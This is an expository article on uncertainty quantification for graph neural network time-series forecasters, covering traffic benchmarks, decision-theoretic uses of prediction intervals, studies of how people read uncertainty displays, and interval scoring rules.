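# Uncertainty quantification for graph neural networks in high-stakes time-series forecasting

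## Graph forecasters, state estimators and prediction intervals

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data on a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The network updates each node using the values of its neighbours. A spatiotemporal GNN combines this with a sequence model, which processes a series of values in order, to forecast a time series at every node at once. Researchers have applied spatiotemporal GNNs to road speeds, air quality, electricity demand and epidemics. Most of these models return a single number for each place and time. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off that number may be, in a form that can be checked against later observations.

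Much of the work began with traffic, and a road network is also the easiest case to picture.

### A road network as a graph

Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, set out a construction that many later papers copied. The nodes are loop detectors, wire coils under the road surface that register passing cars. The weight of the edge from sensor $i$ to sensor $j$ depends on the driving distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

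$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases}\exp\left(-d_{ij}^2/\sigma^2\right) & \text{if } d_{ij}\le\kappa\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances and $\kappa$ is a cutoff the modeller picks. Sensors very close together get a weight near 1, sensors a distance $\sigma$ apart get 0.37 if $\sigma \le \kappa$, and sensors more than $\kappa$ apart have no edge between them.

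The weights $w_{ij}$ are based on driving distance because two detectors on opposite carriageways of the same freeway may be only a few metres apart, yet their speeds can differ completely. To get from one to the other, a driver has to find an exit and come back. Driving distance also depends on direction, so $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ji}$ may differ.

*Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026) calls the road graph a modelling decision. It cites an experiment with a tool named STM-Graph that kept the forecasting model fixed and changed only how raw data became a graph. This change shifted the error scores by far more than the gaps between competing models.

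### One forecast, step by step

Suppose it is 8:00 and the task is to forecast speeds at every sensor for the next hour. The inputs are the last twelve five-minute readings at each sensor, the time of day and day of the week, and perhaps fixed facts such as the number of lanes. Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a tutorial, fit a broad family of models into three lines:

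$$h_{i,t-1}^{0} = \text{Encoder}\left(x_{i,t-1},\, u_{i,t-1},\, v_i\right)$$

$$H_{t-1}^{l+1} = \text{STMP}^{l}\left(H_{\le t-1}^{l},\, E_{\le t-1}\right), \quad l = 0,\dots,L-1$$

$$\hat{x}_{i,\,t:t+T} = \text{Decoder}\left(h_{i,t-1}^{L},\, u_{i,\,t:t+T}\right)$$

In the top line, $x$ is the reading at node $i$, $u$ holds inputs that change with time, such as the time of day, and $v$ holds fixed facts about the site. The encoder turns these into $h$, a vector that represents the node. Spatiotemporal message passing (STMP) then applies $L$ layers that mix information across time and along the edges $E$, and $H$ contains the representations of all nodes. The decoder, or readout, converts each node's final representation into forecasts for the next $T$ steps.

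The simplest way to fill in the middle line is to deal with time first and space afterwards. A sequence encoder runs over the twelve readings at each sensor and compresses them into one vector, so a sensor where speed has dropped from 60 to 40 miles per hour ends up with a different vector from one where traffic flows steadily. The encoder has the same weights at every sensor. Then comes message passing between neighbours, which in its plainest form is

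$$h_i^{l+1} = \xi\Big(A\,h_i^{l} + \sum_{j\in N(i)} w_{ji}\,B\,h_j^{l}\Big)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours with an edge into node $i$, $A$ and $B$ are matrices that training adjusts, and $\xi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neighbour contributes its own vector, scaled by the edge weight. After one round a node's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two rounds their neighbours as well, so a queue forming further down the road can lower the forecast at a sensor where traffic still moves freely. Finally the readout maps each vector to twelve numbers, the speeds for 8:05 through 9:00.

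Other designs interleave temporal and spatial processing. DCRNN, proposed by Li and colleagues, is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and it passes messages inside every update of that memory. It gives separate weights to upstream and downstream traffic. DCRNN is no longer among the most accurate models, but much of the early work on uncertainty in traffic forecasting used it as the base model.

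The graph may help less when the model can already tell sensors apart. On the Los Angeles data described below, Cini and colleagues measured a mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the error) of 3.54 mph for a sequence model that uses no data from neighbouring sensors, and 3.24 mph after adding message passing. When they gave every sensor its own trainable vector, so that the model could distinguish locations, the sequence model alone reached 3.15 mph, and message passing lowered that only to 3.06 mph.

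### METR-LA, the usual test set

Li and colleagues introduced the METR-LA dataset with DCRNN. It contains five-minute average speeds from 207 loop detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County, from 1 March to 30 June 2012. The series has 34,272 time steps, or 119 days, three fewer than the calendar span. The graph has 1,515 edges according to *SIMBAD* (2026), or about seven per sensor. In the standard task, a model takes twelve readings and forecasts the next twelve, up to 60 minutes ahead. The first 70% of the period is used for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. Missing readings appear in the files as zeros, so a model trained without masking them learns to expect stationary traffic.

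The scores below, from *ST-GFM* (Bohra and Vijay, 2026), are MAE in miles per hour. The DCRNN and TITAN scores come from the papers that proposed those models, and Bohra and Vijay computed the rest with one set of code.

| Forecaster | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading, repeated | 3.56 | 4.15 | 5.15 |
| Average for that time of the week | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| DCRNN (2017) | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 |
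| STAEformer, retrained | 2.55 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| ST-GFM (2026) | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| TITAN | 2.41 | 2.72 | 3.08 |

Nine years of new architectures reduced the hour-ahead error by about half a mile per hour. Even that gain is somewhat uncertain, because the two older models that Bohra and Vijay retrained scored 3.7% to 7.7% better than in their original papers. That difference is as large as ST-GFM's lead over the strongest published competitors.

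Bohra and Vijay report their 60-minute result as an average error of 3.098 ± 0.017. The ± 0.017 describes how much that average varied over five training runs from different random starting points. It does not measure how far the traffic speed at 9:00 tomorrow may lie from the forecast.

METR-LA is also old and narrow. Its test portion covers about 24 days in June 2012. Those days yield thousands of test windows, but consecutive windows share eleven of their twelve steps, so they provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separate windows would. In *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling*, Velikonivtsev, Alimaskina and colleagues (2025) observe that most papers on traffic forecasting with GNNs test only on METR-LA, PEMS-BAY from the Bay Area, or other extracts from the same Californian monitoring system. The sensors are sparse and sit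 on highways, and the true road links are missing. As an alternative, they released speeds and volumes from July to November 2024 for every road segment in two cities, the larger of which has almost 100,000 segments. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that a field with so few test networks risks tuning its models to those networks rather than to traffic in general. There is some sign of this even within California, where SIMBAD beat its best competitor by 2.9% on PEMS-BAY but trailed several older models on METR-LA at 30 minutes.

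Testing on only 24 early-summer days of METR-LA probably harms the evaluation of uncertainty more than that of average accuracy. The width of an interval should depend on how large the errors get in unusual conditions, and those days contain few of them. METR-LA also doesn't test what happens when the sensor network changes. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (2026) provides Californian records running through 2025 in which sensors appear, disappear and sometimes return.

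*Predict-then-Optimize Framework for Public Transport Line Redesign under Fluctuating Traffic Conditions* (2026) needed realistic forecast errors for a Swiss test network with no traffic history, so it trained DCRNN on METR-LA and applied the hour-ahead errors to the Swiss links. The paper justifies this by saying that its subject is optimisation, not forecasting accuracy, and it uses local data for a second case in Beijing. That seems fair for the method, but the amount of uncertainty in the Swiss case is still that of Los Angeles freeways in 2012.

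### Estimating the present

Forecasting predicts future conditions at places with sensors, while state estimation infers current conditions, including at places without sensors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply state estimation to traffic in *Network-wide Freeway Traffic Estimation Using Sparse Sensor Data*. Their graph uses the same kind of distance weights as DCRNN's, but only some of the nodes have detectors. The model takes a window of speeds from those nodes and infers the speeds at all the others over the same window. Agencies need these estimates because they cannot afford detectors on every stretch of road.

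State estimation is hard because unmeasured nodes have no past readings. A forecaster can use months of readings from the sensor it predicts, while a state estimator has to infer an unmeasured node's value from the graph. Many earlier GNN estimators put zeros at the unmeasured nodes, and message passing then spread the zeros as if they were real readings.

Estimates for a stretch of road without a detector are also harder to check, because the true speed there is never measured. Where there is a detector, it records the true speed an hour after the forecast, which gives the residual (the observed value minus the forecast). To test estimates for unmeasured roads, researchers withhold the data from some existing detectors and treat those sites as unmeasured. This works to the extent that the withheld sites resemble the places that never had a detector. The equations differ between estimators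 and are covered later, with power grids and other state estimators.

### From one number to an interval

A point forecast made at 8:00 for the speed a sensor will record at 9:00 is a single value, such as 62 mph, with no estimate of how far off it may be.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. Mallick, Balaprakash and Macfarlane (2022), in *Deep-Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting*, use an example with a lower quantile of 60.97 mph and an upper quantile of 63.33 mph. If these are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, the speed should fall below 60.97 mph one time in forty and above 63.33 mph equally often. Together they form a 95% prediction interval, 2.36 mph wide. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, called the nominal level, which is 95% here.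 This interval would contain a detector reading of 61.87 mph but not one of 58.87 mph.

A 95% prediction interval should miss one outcome in twenty, so a single miss doesn't show that the intervals are wrong. Testing them requires counting misses over many forecasts. If a sensor produces 288 readings a day, about 14 should fall outside their 95% intervals. If 40 do, the coverage, which is the share of outcomes inside their intervals, is 86%, and anyone who planned around 95% has taken on nearly three times the risk of a miss that they expected. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given probability $p$ should happen with relative frequency $p$ (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*).

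A calibrated prediction interval can still be too wide to be useful. An interval that spans nearly every speed a sensor has ever recorded can have the right coverage and be of no use to a traffic controller. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore propose making forecasts as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks*, likewise pair the average width of intervals with a check on coverage. Scoring formulas combine width and coverage into one number. Some models output a whole predictive distribution instead of only an interval, so a user can read off any quantile.

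One of two reasons an interval can be wide is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the outcome that remains however well the model is fitted to the given inputs. For example, the speed at 9 a.m. varies greatly from day to day at some sensors, and collecting more records of the same kind will not reduce this variation.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or a wrong model, so more data or a better model could reduce it. If a road layout has changed since training, the old records no longer describe its traffic, and the model's forecasts there deserve less trust until new records come in.

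Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and the data available to it. Researchers dispute how well anyone can separate the two in practice.

### How intervals came to graph forecasting

Prediction intervals are much older than GNNs. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that they tend to be too narrow, because accuracy on new data is often worse than the fit to old data suggests. Traffic researchers had also computed intervals, but for one location at a time. DCRNN and its successors modelled the whole network but returned only point forecasts. Wu and colleagues then tried six ways of getting intervals out of DCRNN, and in 2022 Mallick and colleagues added a seventh, an ensemble of 25 models. There was still no agreement on how wide the intervals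 should be. On the same METR-LA task, at the same nominal level of 95%, the average width of the hour-ahead intervals ranged from 8.4 to 18.8 mph depending on the method. Some newer models produce distributions directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *UQGNN*, built a model for taxi, bus and bicycle traffic that outputs a mean for each quantity and a matrix of how the quantities vary together. Yet they still described most spatiotemporal models as deterministic. Cini and colleagues confined their tutorial of the same year to point forecasts, and ST-GFM, close to the top of the METR-LA table in November 2026, returns one speed per sensor and time step.

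## What a single forecast leaves out

Which of the possible speeds a point forecast gives depends on the loss, the measure of error that training makes as small as possible.

### Means and medians

Let $Y$ be the outcome and $a$ the forecast. For squared error,

$$E\left[(Y-a)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \left(E[Y]-a\right)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $a$, so the squared error is smallest on average when $a$ equals the mean, $E[Y]$. With absolute error, a small increase in $a$ raises the error when the outcome is below $a$ and lowers it by the same amount when the outcome is above. These effects cancel when half the outcomes fall on each side, so the best $a$ is the median. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training on squared error therefore yields the mean of the outcome given the inputs, and training on absolute error yields the median.

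Suppose a traffic sensor reads 60 mph on 70% of mornings and 25 mph on the other 30%, when there is a jam, and the 8:00 inputs don't indicate whether there will be one. The mean is 49.5 mph, a speed this sensor never records. The same averaging blurs the maps of weather models trained on squared error. The median is 60 mph, and would still be 60 mph if jams came on 5% or 45% of mornings.

Each number is the best possible forecast under its own loss function. Whether the omitted information matters depends on how someone uses the forecast.

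### How many beds to prepare

Suppose a hospital expects 40 patients tomorrow. Every patient without a bed costs it 9 units, and every spare bed costs 1 unit. If it prepares $b$ beds and $D$ patients arrive, its expected cost is

$$C(b) = 9\,E\left[\max(D-b,0)\right] + E\left[\max(b-D,0)\right]$$

One more bed saves 9 units if demand exceeds $b$ and wastes 1 unit if it doesn't. The hospital should therefore add beds as long as $9\,P(D>b)$ is larger than $P(D\le b)$, and stop when $b$ reaches the 90% quantile of demand, where $P(D\le b)=0.9$. More generally, if a missing bed costs $c_u$ and a spare one costs $c_o$, the best number of beds is the quantile of demand at level $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$.

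Suppose demand for beds follows a normal distribution with mean 40. If the standard deviation is 5, the 90% quantile is $40 + 1.28\times 5$, or about 46 beds. If the standard deviation is 15, it is about 59. The point forecast is 40 in both cases under either loss, because the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal.

A hospital that prepares exactly 40 beds runs short on half of all days. At a standard deviation of 15, preparing 40 beds costs an average of 59.8 units a day, compared with 26.3 for preparing for the 90% quantile. At a standard deviation of 5, the costs are 19.9 and 8.8. Even the best plan has some cost because the hospital doesn't know how many patients will come.

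### When one number is enough

The 40-bed plan does badly because a missing bed and a spare bed have unequal costs. If the costs were equal, the formula would give the 50% quantile, and 40 beds would be the best choice whatever the spread. An interval would then add nothing to the point forecast for that decision.

A single number can be enough even when over-predicting and under-predicting are not equally harmful, as long as the modeller knows in advance how harmful each is. A network trained with a different loss can output the 90% quantile directly, and the hospital could act on that number. So the argument applies more to relying on a single *central* number than to single numbers in general.

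The case for reporting more than a single number is stronger when several people use the same forecast. A ward for which a missing bed is only three times as bad as a spare one needs the 75% quantile, about 50 beds at a standard deviation of 15, and it can't get this from the 40 or the 59 alone. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people who weigh errors differently from the model's loss can still use calibrated probabilities to trade off their own risks.

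If the spread of its forecast errors stays constant, the hospital can add a fixed safety margin to every point forecast without any model of uncertainty. For example, if the standard deviation is always 15, past residuals will show that about 19 extra beds are enough on 90% of days. Suppose instead that half of all days are calm, with a standard deviation of 5, and half are unsettled, with a standard deviation of 15, while the point forecast stays at 40. The best fixed margin is then about 13 beds. The table gives the average cost per day of each plan.

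| Plan | Calm days | Unsettled days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 beds | 19.9 | 59.8 | 39.9 |
| 53 beds, every day | 13.0 | 29.1 | 21.0 |
| The 90% quantile for that kind of day | 8.8 | 26.3 | 17.5 |

The fixed margin is crude, but it achieves about 84% of the possible saving, so an interval model should have to beat it, and not just a point forecast, before anyone adopts it. The margin's weakness is that it leaves more risk on some days than others. Averaged over all days, 53 beds are enough 90% of the time, but on unsettled days the hospital runs short about one day in five.

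How much a model can improve on a fixed margin depends on how much the spread varies and whether the model can predict the change. In weather forecasting, it often can. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, point out that ensemble methods, which run many forecasts side by side, make it possible to estimate the likely error of each forecast separately.

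### When the edges are uncertain

A GNN's forecast may also leave out information about the graph. Road closures and detours change which roads connect, often without any record in the data. Some models therefore learn a probability for each edge while learning to forecast. Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024) proved in *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty* that training on a point loss can get those probabilities wrong.

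They assume that the data arise as

$$y = f^*(x, A), \qquad A \sim P_A^*$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, and $A$ the adjacency matrix, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which edges are present. The graph $A$ is hidden and changes at random from one observation to the next. The model has the same form, with a learned function $f_\psi$ and a learned distribution $P_A^\theta$ over graphs. Since each possible graph gives its own output, the model has a whole distribution of outputs for every $x$, and its point forecast is the median or mean of that distribution. The proof shows that the point loss reaches its minimum whenever this median or mean matches the true one, even if the rest of the distribution is wrong.

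An example with one edge shows why. Suppose the output is 10 when the edge is present and 0 when it is absent, and the true probability of the edge is 0.75. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median, 10, which is off by 10 a quarter of the time, for an average error of 2.5. A model that has learned a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 also has a median of 10, so its average error is the same as the true model's. But a probability of 0.51 implies a 49% chance that the output is 0, while 0.99 implies a 1% chance. If the edge is a road that sometimes closes, training on this loss cannot reveal how often it does.

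Squared error works in this example because the mean output is 10 times the edge probability, so matching a mean of 7.5 forces the probability to 0.75. With more edges it can fail too. Suppose one edge adds 10 to the output and another adds 5. Edge probabilities of 0.5 and 1 give a mean output of 10, and so do 0.75 and 0.5, but the output is 0 one time in eight with the second pair and never with the first.

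The remedy of Manenti and his co-authors is to compare whole output distributions in place of their centres. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{dist}(\theta,\psi) = E_x\left[\Delta\left(P^*_{y|x},\, P^{\theta,\psi}_{y|x}\right)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of difference that equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. They use the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\Delta = E\left[\kappa(\hat y,\hat y')\right] - 2\,E\left[\kappa(\hat y, y)\right] + E\left[\kappa(y,y')\right]$$

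Here $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are independent outputs of the model, $y$ and $y'$ are independent real outcomes, and $\kappa$ is a kernel, a function that is large when its two arguments are close together. In training, the method samples several graphs from $P_A^\theta$, runs the GNN on each, and compares the outputs with the observed outcome. The first term penalises outputs that bunch together, and the second favours outputs close to the observation. The third doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't affect training.

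If the kernel equals 1 when two outputs match and 0 when they don't, the loss for the single edge is $2(\theta-0.75)^2$, where $\theta$ is the learned edge probability. Its only minimum is at the true value, 0.75.

The guarantee has three conditions. The model family must contain the true function and the true distribution over graphs. Different graphs must produce different outputs for at least some inputs that occur, since otherwise no data could distinguish them. And the learned function must equal the true one. Otherwise, a model could swap the meaning of present and absent edges, learn the probability that an edge is absent instead of present, and still fit every output perfectly. Manenti and colleagues call these conditions rather mild, but the last one looks less mild for a traffic model, whose designers have to learn the function from the same data as the graph.

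Their experiments used synthetic data, because checking the learned edge probabilities requires knowing the real ones. The network had 12 nodes, each possible edge had a probability of either 0 or 0.75, and there were 35,000 input-output pairs. In one test they kept the function fixed and varied the nonzero edge probability from 0.5 to 1. The absolute error was practically flat from 0.725 upwards, while the distribution loss had a clear minimum near the true value of 0.75. In another test they trained the model with the distribution loss from 20 starting points. The learned probabilities were within 0.04 of the real ones on average, and the point forecasts were as accurate as they could be. This also held when they trained the function and the graph distribution together, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

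In this setting, getting the distribution right did not reduce point accuracy, but it took more computation because the GNN has to run once for each sampled graph. The model also had the same architecture as the process that generated the data, an advantage that nobody has with real roads. The paper leaves real datasets to future work.

### Do people decide better when they see the uncertainty?

The hospital in the bed example acts directly on the quantile it computes. Real users read a forecast on a screen and then decide what to do, and several experiments have tested whether showing them the uncertainty helps.

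Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, had people use a mock-up of a real arrival-time app to decide when to be at a bus stop. Each participant made 40 decisions in a row and learned after each one when the bus had come. They earned coins for time spent on something pleasant beforehand and for time at their destination, and lost coins for every minute of waiting at the stop. The coins converted to real money. The analysis covered 408 people, each of whom saw one of ten displays.

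The researchers scored each choice by its expected payoff, as a share of the best expected payoff available, rather than by the trial's outcome. This matters because someone can leave far too late and still catch a delayed bus by luck. Similarly, Hullman and colleagues argue that a doctor who acts on the most probable diagnosis has not decided badly just because the patient turns out to have something rarer.

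The best display was a quantile dotplot with 50 dots. Each dot stands for a 2% chance and sits above a possible arrival time, so a rider can count the dots to the left of a given minute to find the chance of having missed the bus by then. People with this display averaged 97% of the optimal payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a point forecast (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each minute did nearly as well.

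Other displays of uncertainty did less well. A plot of the 50% and 95% prediction intervals was among the weaker ones. A sentence giving the time after which the bus had an 85% chance of arriving was hardly better than showing no uncertainty, and people barely improved with it over the 40 trials. Similar sentences using 60% or 99% came close to the dotplots. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single probability level is inflexible because the level a rider needs depends on the consequences of missing the bus, which is the same reasoning as in the bed formula.

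Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied this question for weather in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation supervised by Joslyn, describes in detail three experiments using a task devised by Roulston and colleagues. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 simulated winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and could salt the roads for \$1,000. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a \$6,000 penalty. Salting therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing exceeds one in six.

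Some students saw only the temperature, such as 35°F. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Another group saw the temperature with advice on whether to salt, which followed the one-in-six rule exactly. For half of the days, LeClerc kept the temperature forecasts the same but doubled the spread of the outcomes, much like raising the standard deviation from 5 to 15 in the bed example. The table shows how much more each group could expect to lose per day than under the best possible policy, depending on which half it saw first.

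| What students saw with the temperature | Accurate half first: accurate days | Accurate half first: inaccurate days | Inaccurate half first: accurate days | Inaccurate half first: inaccurate days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$140 | \$521 | \$179 | \$453 |
| Advice | \$127 | \$459 | \$169 | \$382 |
| Chance in percent | \$91 | \$355 | \$165 | \$452 |
| Days out of 100 | \$89 | \$320 | \$165 | \$400 |

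Among the 150 students who began with the accurate half, those who saw the chance of freezing lost much less. They also reacted correctly to the larger spread in the inaccurate half. On days when salting was the right choice in both halves, they salted 64% of the time in the accurate half and 72% in the inaccurate half. Students who didn't see the chance of freezing responded to the larger forecast errors by salting less often, 58% of the time instead of 63%, when they needed to take more precautions.

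Among the 134 students who began with the inaccurate half, what they saw made no significant difference. They also trusted the later, accurate forecasts less than the other students had. People who start with bad forecasts seem to get little from a stated probability, even a reliable one.

When the chance of freezing was only just high enough to justify salting, between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than those who didn't, perhaps because 20% sounds small. LeClerc argues that combining the probability with advice solves this. In the experiment that tested the combination, students given both did better overall than those given only a temperature, but they were about as likely not to salt when they should have. The experiment had no group that saw the probability without advice, so we can't tell how much the advice contributed.

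The advice alone did not significantly improve the students' decisions, even though it was the correct answer to their problem on every day of the game. In a follow-up experiment, explaining the calculation behind the advice didn't help either. These results suggest that one well-chosen number may not be enough. If a hospital's model outputs only a recommended bed count, its managers may override it.

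### Intervals that don't help

The evidence is worse for plain prediction intervals, which most graph forecasting methods produce. In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010) asked people to set production levels for the following week. Either making too little cost twice as much per unit as making too much, or making too much cost twice as much as making too little. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals did not improve decisions, and people given intervals adjusted less to the unequal costs than people given a point forecast.

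One possible reason follows from the bed formula. With costs of two to one, the best production level is the 67% quantile of demand, or the 33% quantile if the costs are reversed. Neither is near the ends of a 95% interval. If demand is normally distributed, the right level is only about a fifth of the way from the centre to the end of the interval, which few people could work out by eye. The paper proposes a rule of thumb for estimating this level and calculates that applying it to 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions. The hospital's case is easier because its 90% quantile is the upper end of an 80% interval.

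More information can also lead to worse decisions. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal) found that participants who received scenarios of future demand along with past sales set production levels further from the optimum than those who saw only past sales.

The study closest to the bed example is *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tested a planning tool on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their deputies. The tool showed forecasts of care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days, with or without a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval. The forecasts came from a sequence model without a graph, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions.

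Most participants could not read the bands. When asked which days had the least uncertain demand forecast, they scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 means naming all the right days and no others. Many looked for the band's peak or trough instead of its width, despite a note explaining that width shows uncertainty. With a version that also showed how past forecasts had turned out, participants scored 0.28 on the same question, though they got better at spotting the days when absences were most uncertain. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??", and average confidence in decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the band appeared.

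This is good evidence that nurses and planners misread intervals, but much weaker evidence that intervals make their decisions worse. Scores for finding the days that needed a staffing change did not differ significantly (0.96 without the band and 0.94 with it), and the tool already highlighted those days. No one had to choose how many nurses to put on a shift and then face the consequences of a wrong choice. Rollwagen and colleagues also found no link between confidence and accuracy, so the drop in confidence may not be a bad thing, since people could have been overconfident without the band.

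Experts misread intervals as well. Conformal prediction builds intervals from a finished model's errors on held-out data. Hullman and colleagues found published papers that describe it as giving "personalized" uncertainty for each case, but the standard guarantee holds only on average over all cases, as with the fixed margin of 13 beds. Hullman and colleagues also argue that users have to invent a rule for choosing within a prediction set, the counterpart of an interval for categorical outcomes, whereas a calibrated probability translates directly into a decision.

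The experiments that found a benefit fit this argument. Riders can find the quantile they need by counting dots in a dotplot, and participants given a probability of freezing can compare it directly with one in six. Unlike the hospital staff, both groups also saw the outcome of every decision and had dozens of chances to learn. When users know how bad each kind of error would be, the forecast should probably display the quantile or probability their decision depends on, with the rest of the distribution available to anyone who wants to check it.

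The bus riders and the road managers also had the advantage of correct probabilities. Fernandes and colleagues drew each bus's arrival from the distribution on the screen, and LeClerc checked that freezing nights came about as often as the stated chances implied. A graph forecaster's probabilities are not guaranteed to be right. If the hospital's model reports a standard deviation of 5 when the true value is 15, the hospital will prepare 46 beds, run short on a third of days instead of the planned tenth, and pay an average of 39.6 units a day. That is still less than the 59.8 it would pay by trusting the point forecast, but about 50% more than the 26.3 it would pay with the correct standard deviation.

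## How to score a prediction interval

The hospital needs a rule for scoring past intervals against outcomes to find out whether its model's standard deviation of 5 should have been 15.

### Coverage and width

Let $[l_{t,i},\,u_{t,i}]$ be the interval for node $i$ at time $t$, and $y_{t,i}$ the outcome. Over $N$ nodes and $T$ time steps,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{l_{t,i}\le y_{t,i}\le u_{t,i}\}$$

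$$\text{Mean width} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_{t,i}-l_{t,i}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Prediction intervals should be scored on width as well as coverage. Someone who forecasts 0 to 100 mph nineteen times out of twenty, and an impossible speed the twentieth time, gets 95% coverage without looking at any data, but with a mean width of about 95 mph. Real methods with similar coverage can also differ in width, though less extremely. On the METR-LA traffic dataset, *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series* (Cini, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) reports two methods that covered 88.9% and 88.8% of outcomes with mean widths of 24.1 and 16.1 mph.

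Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CONTINA* that a plan for moving shared bikes around a city has to allow for every level of demand inside the interval, so an overly wide interval makes the plan too cautious.

When one method has narrower intervals and another has better coverage, deciding which is better requires specifying how much extra width is acceptable to avoid a miss.

### The interval score

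For an interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$, the interval score, also called the Winkler score, is

$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbb{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbb{1}\{y>u\}$$

A lower interval score is better, and the score has the same unit as the data. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting*, compared methods for graph forecasters by their average interval score over many forecasts.

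The earlier 95% interval, from 60.97 to 63.33 mph, has a width of 2.36. If the detector records 58.87 mph, the outcome lies 2.10 below the lower end. Since $2/\alpha = 2/0.05 = 40$, the penalty is $40\times 2.10 = 84.00$ and the score is 86.36. (This example comes from Mallick and colleagues, who print 82.36 because of an arithmetic error.) An outcome of 61.87 would score 2.36, because there is no penalty inside the interval. An outcome of 60.96, just outside it, would score 2.76, so a near miss adds little to the score.

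The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles the best ends for the interval, by the same reasoning as for the hospital's beds. Raising the upper end $u$ improves the expected score as long as $P(Y>u)$ exceeds $\alpha/2$, which is true until $u$ reaches the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile. At the 95% level, the best upper end is the number of beds to prepare if a missing bed costs 39 times as much as a spare one.

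A single quantile has its own score, the pinball loss. For a forecast $r$ of the quantile at level $q$,

$$\ell_q(r;y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-r) & \text{if } y\ge r\\ (1-q)\,(r-y) & \text{if } y<r\end{cases}$$

The interval score is $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. In the example, the lower end contributes $0.975\times 2.10 = 2.0475$ and the upper end contributes $0.025\times 4.46 = 0.1115$. Multiplying their sum by 40 again gives 86.36.

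### Proper scores

A score is proper if honest forecasts score best on average. Write $S(P,y)$ for the score of a forecast distribution $P$ when the outcome is $y$, and $S(P,Q)$ for its average when outcomes follow the distribution $Q$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper score by

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

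A forecaster who believes $Q$ then can't expect to do better by reporting anything else. The score is strictly proper if $P=Q$ is the only forecast that reaches the minimum. The interval score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on only two quantiles of the forecast.

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows why this property matters even to someone who already considers coverage and width together. In their artificial series, the value after $x$ is normally distributed with mean $x/2$ and standard deviation $|1+x/2|$, so the right width changes at every step. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts.

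| Interval | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
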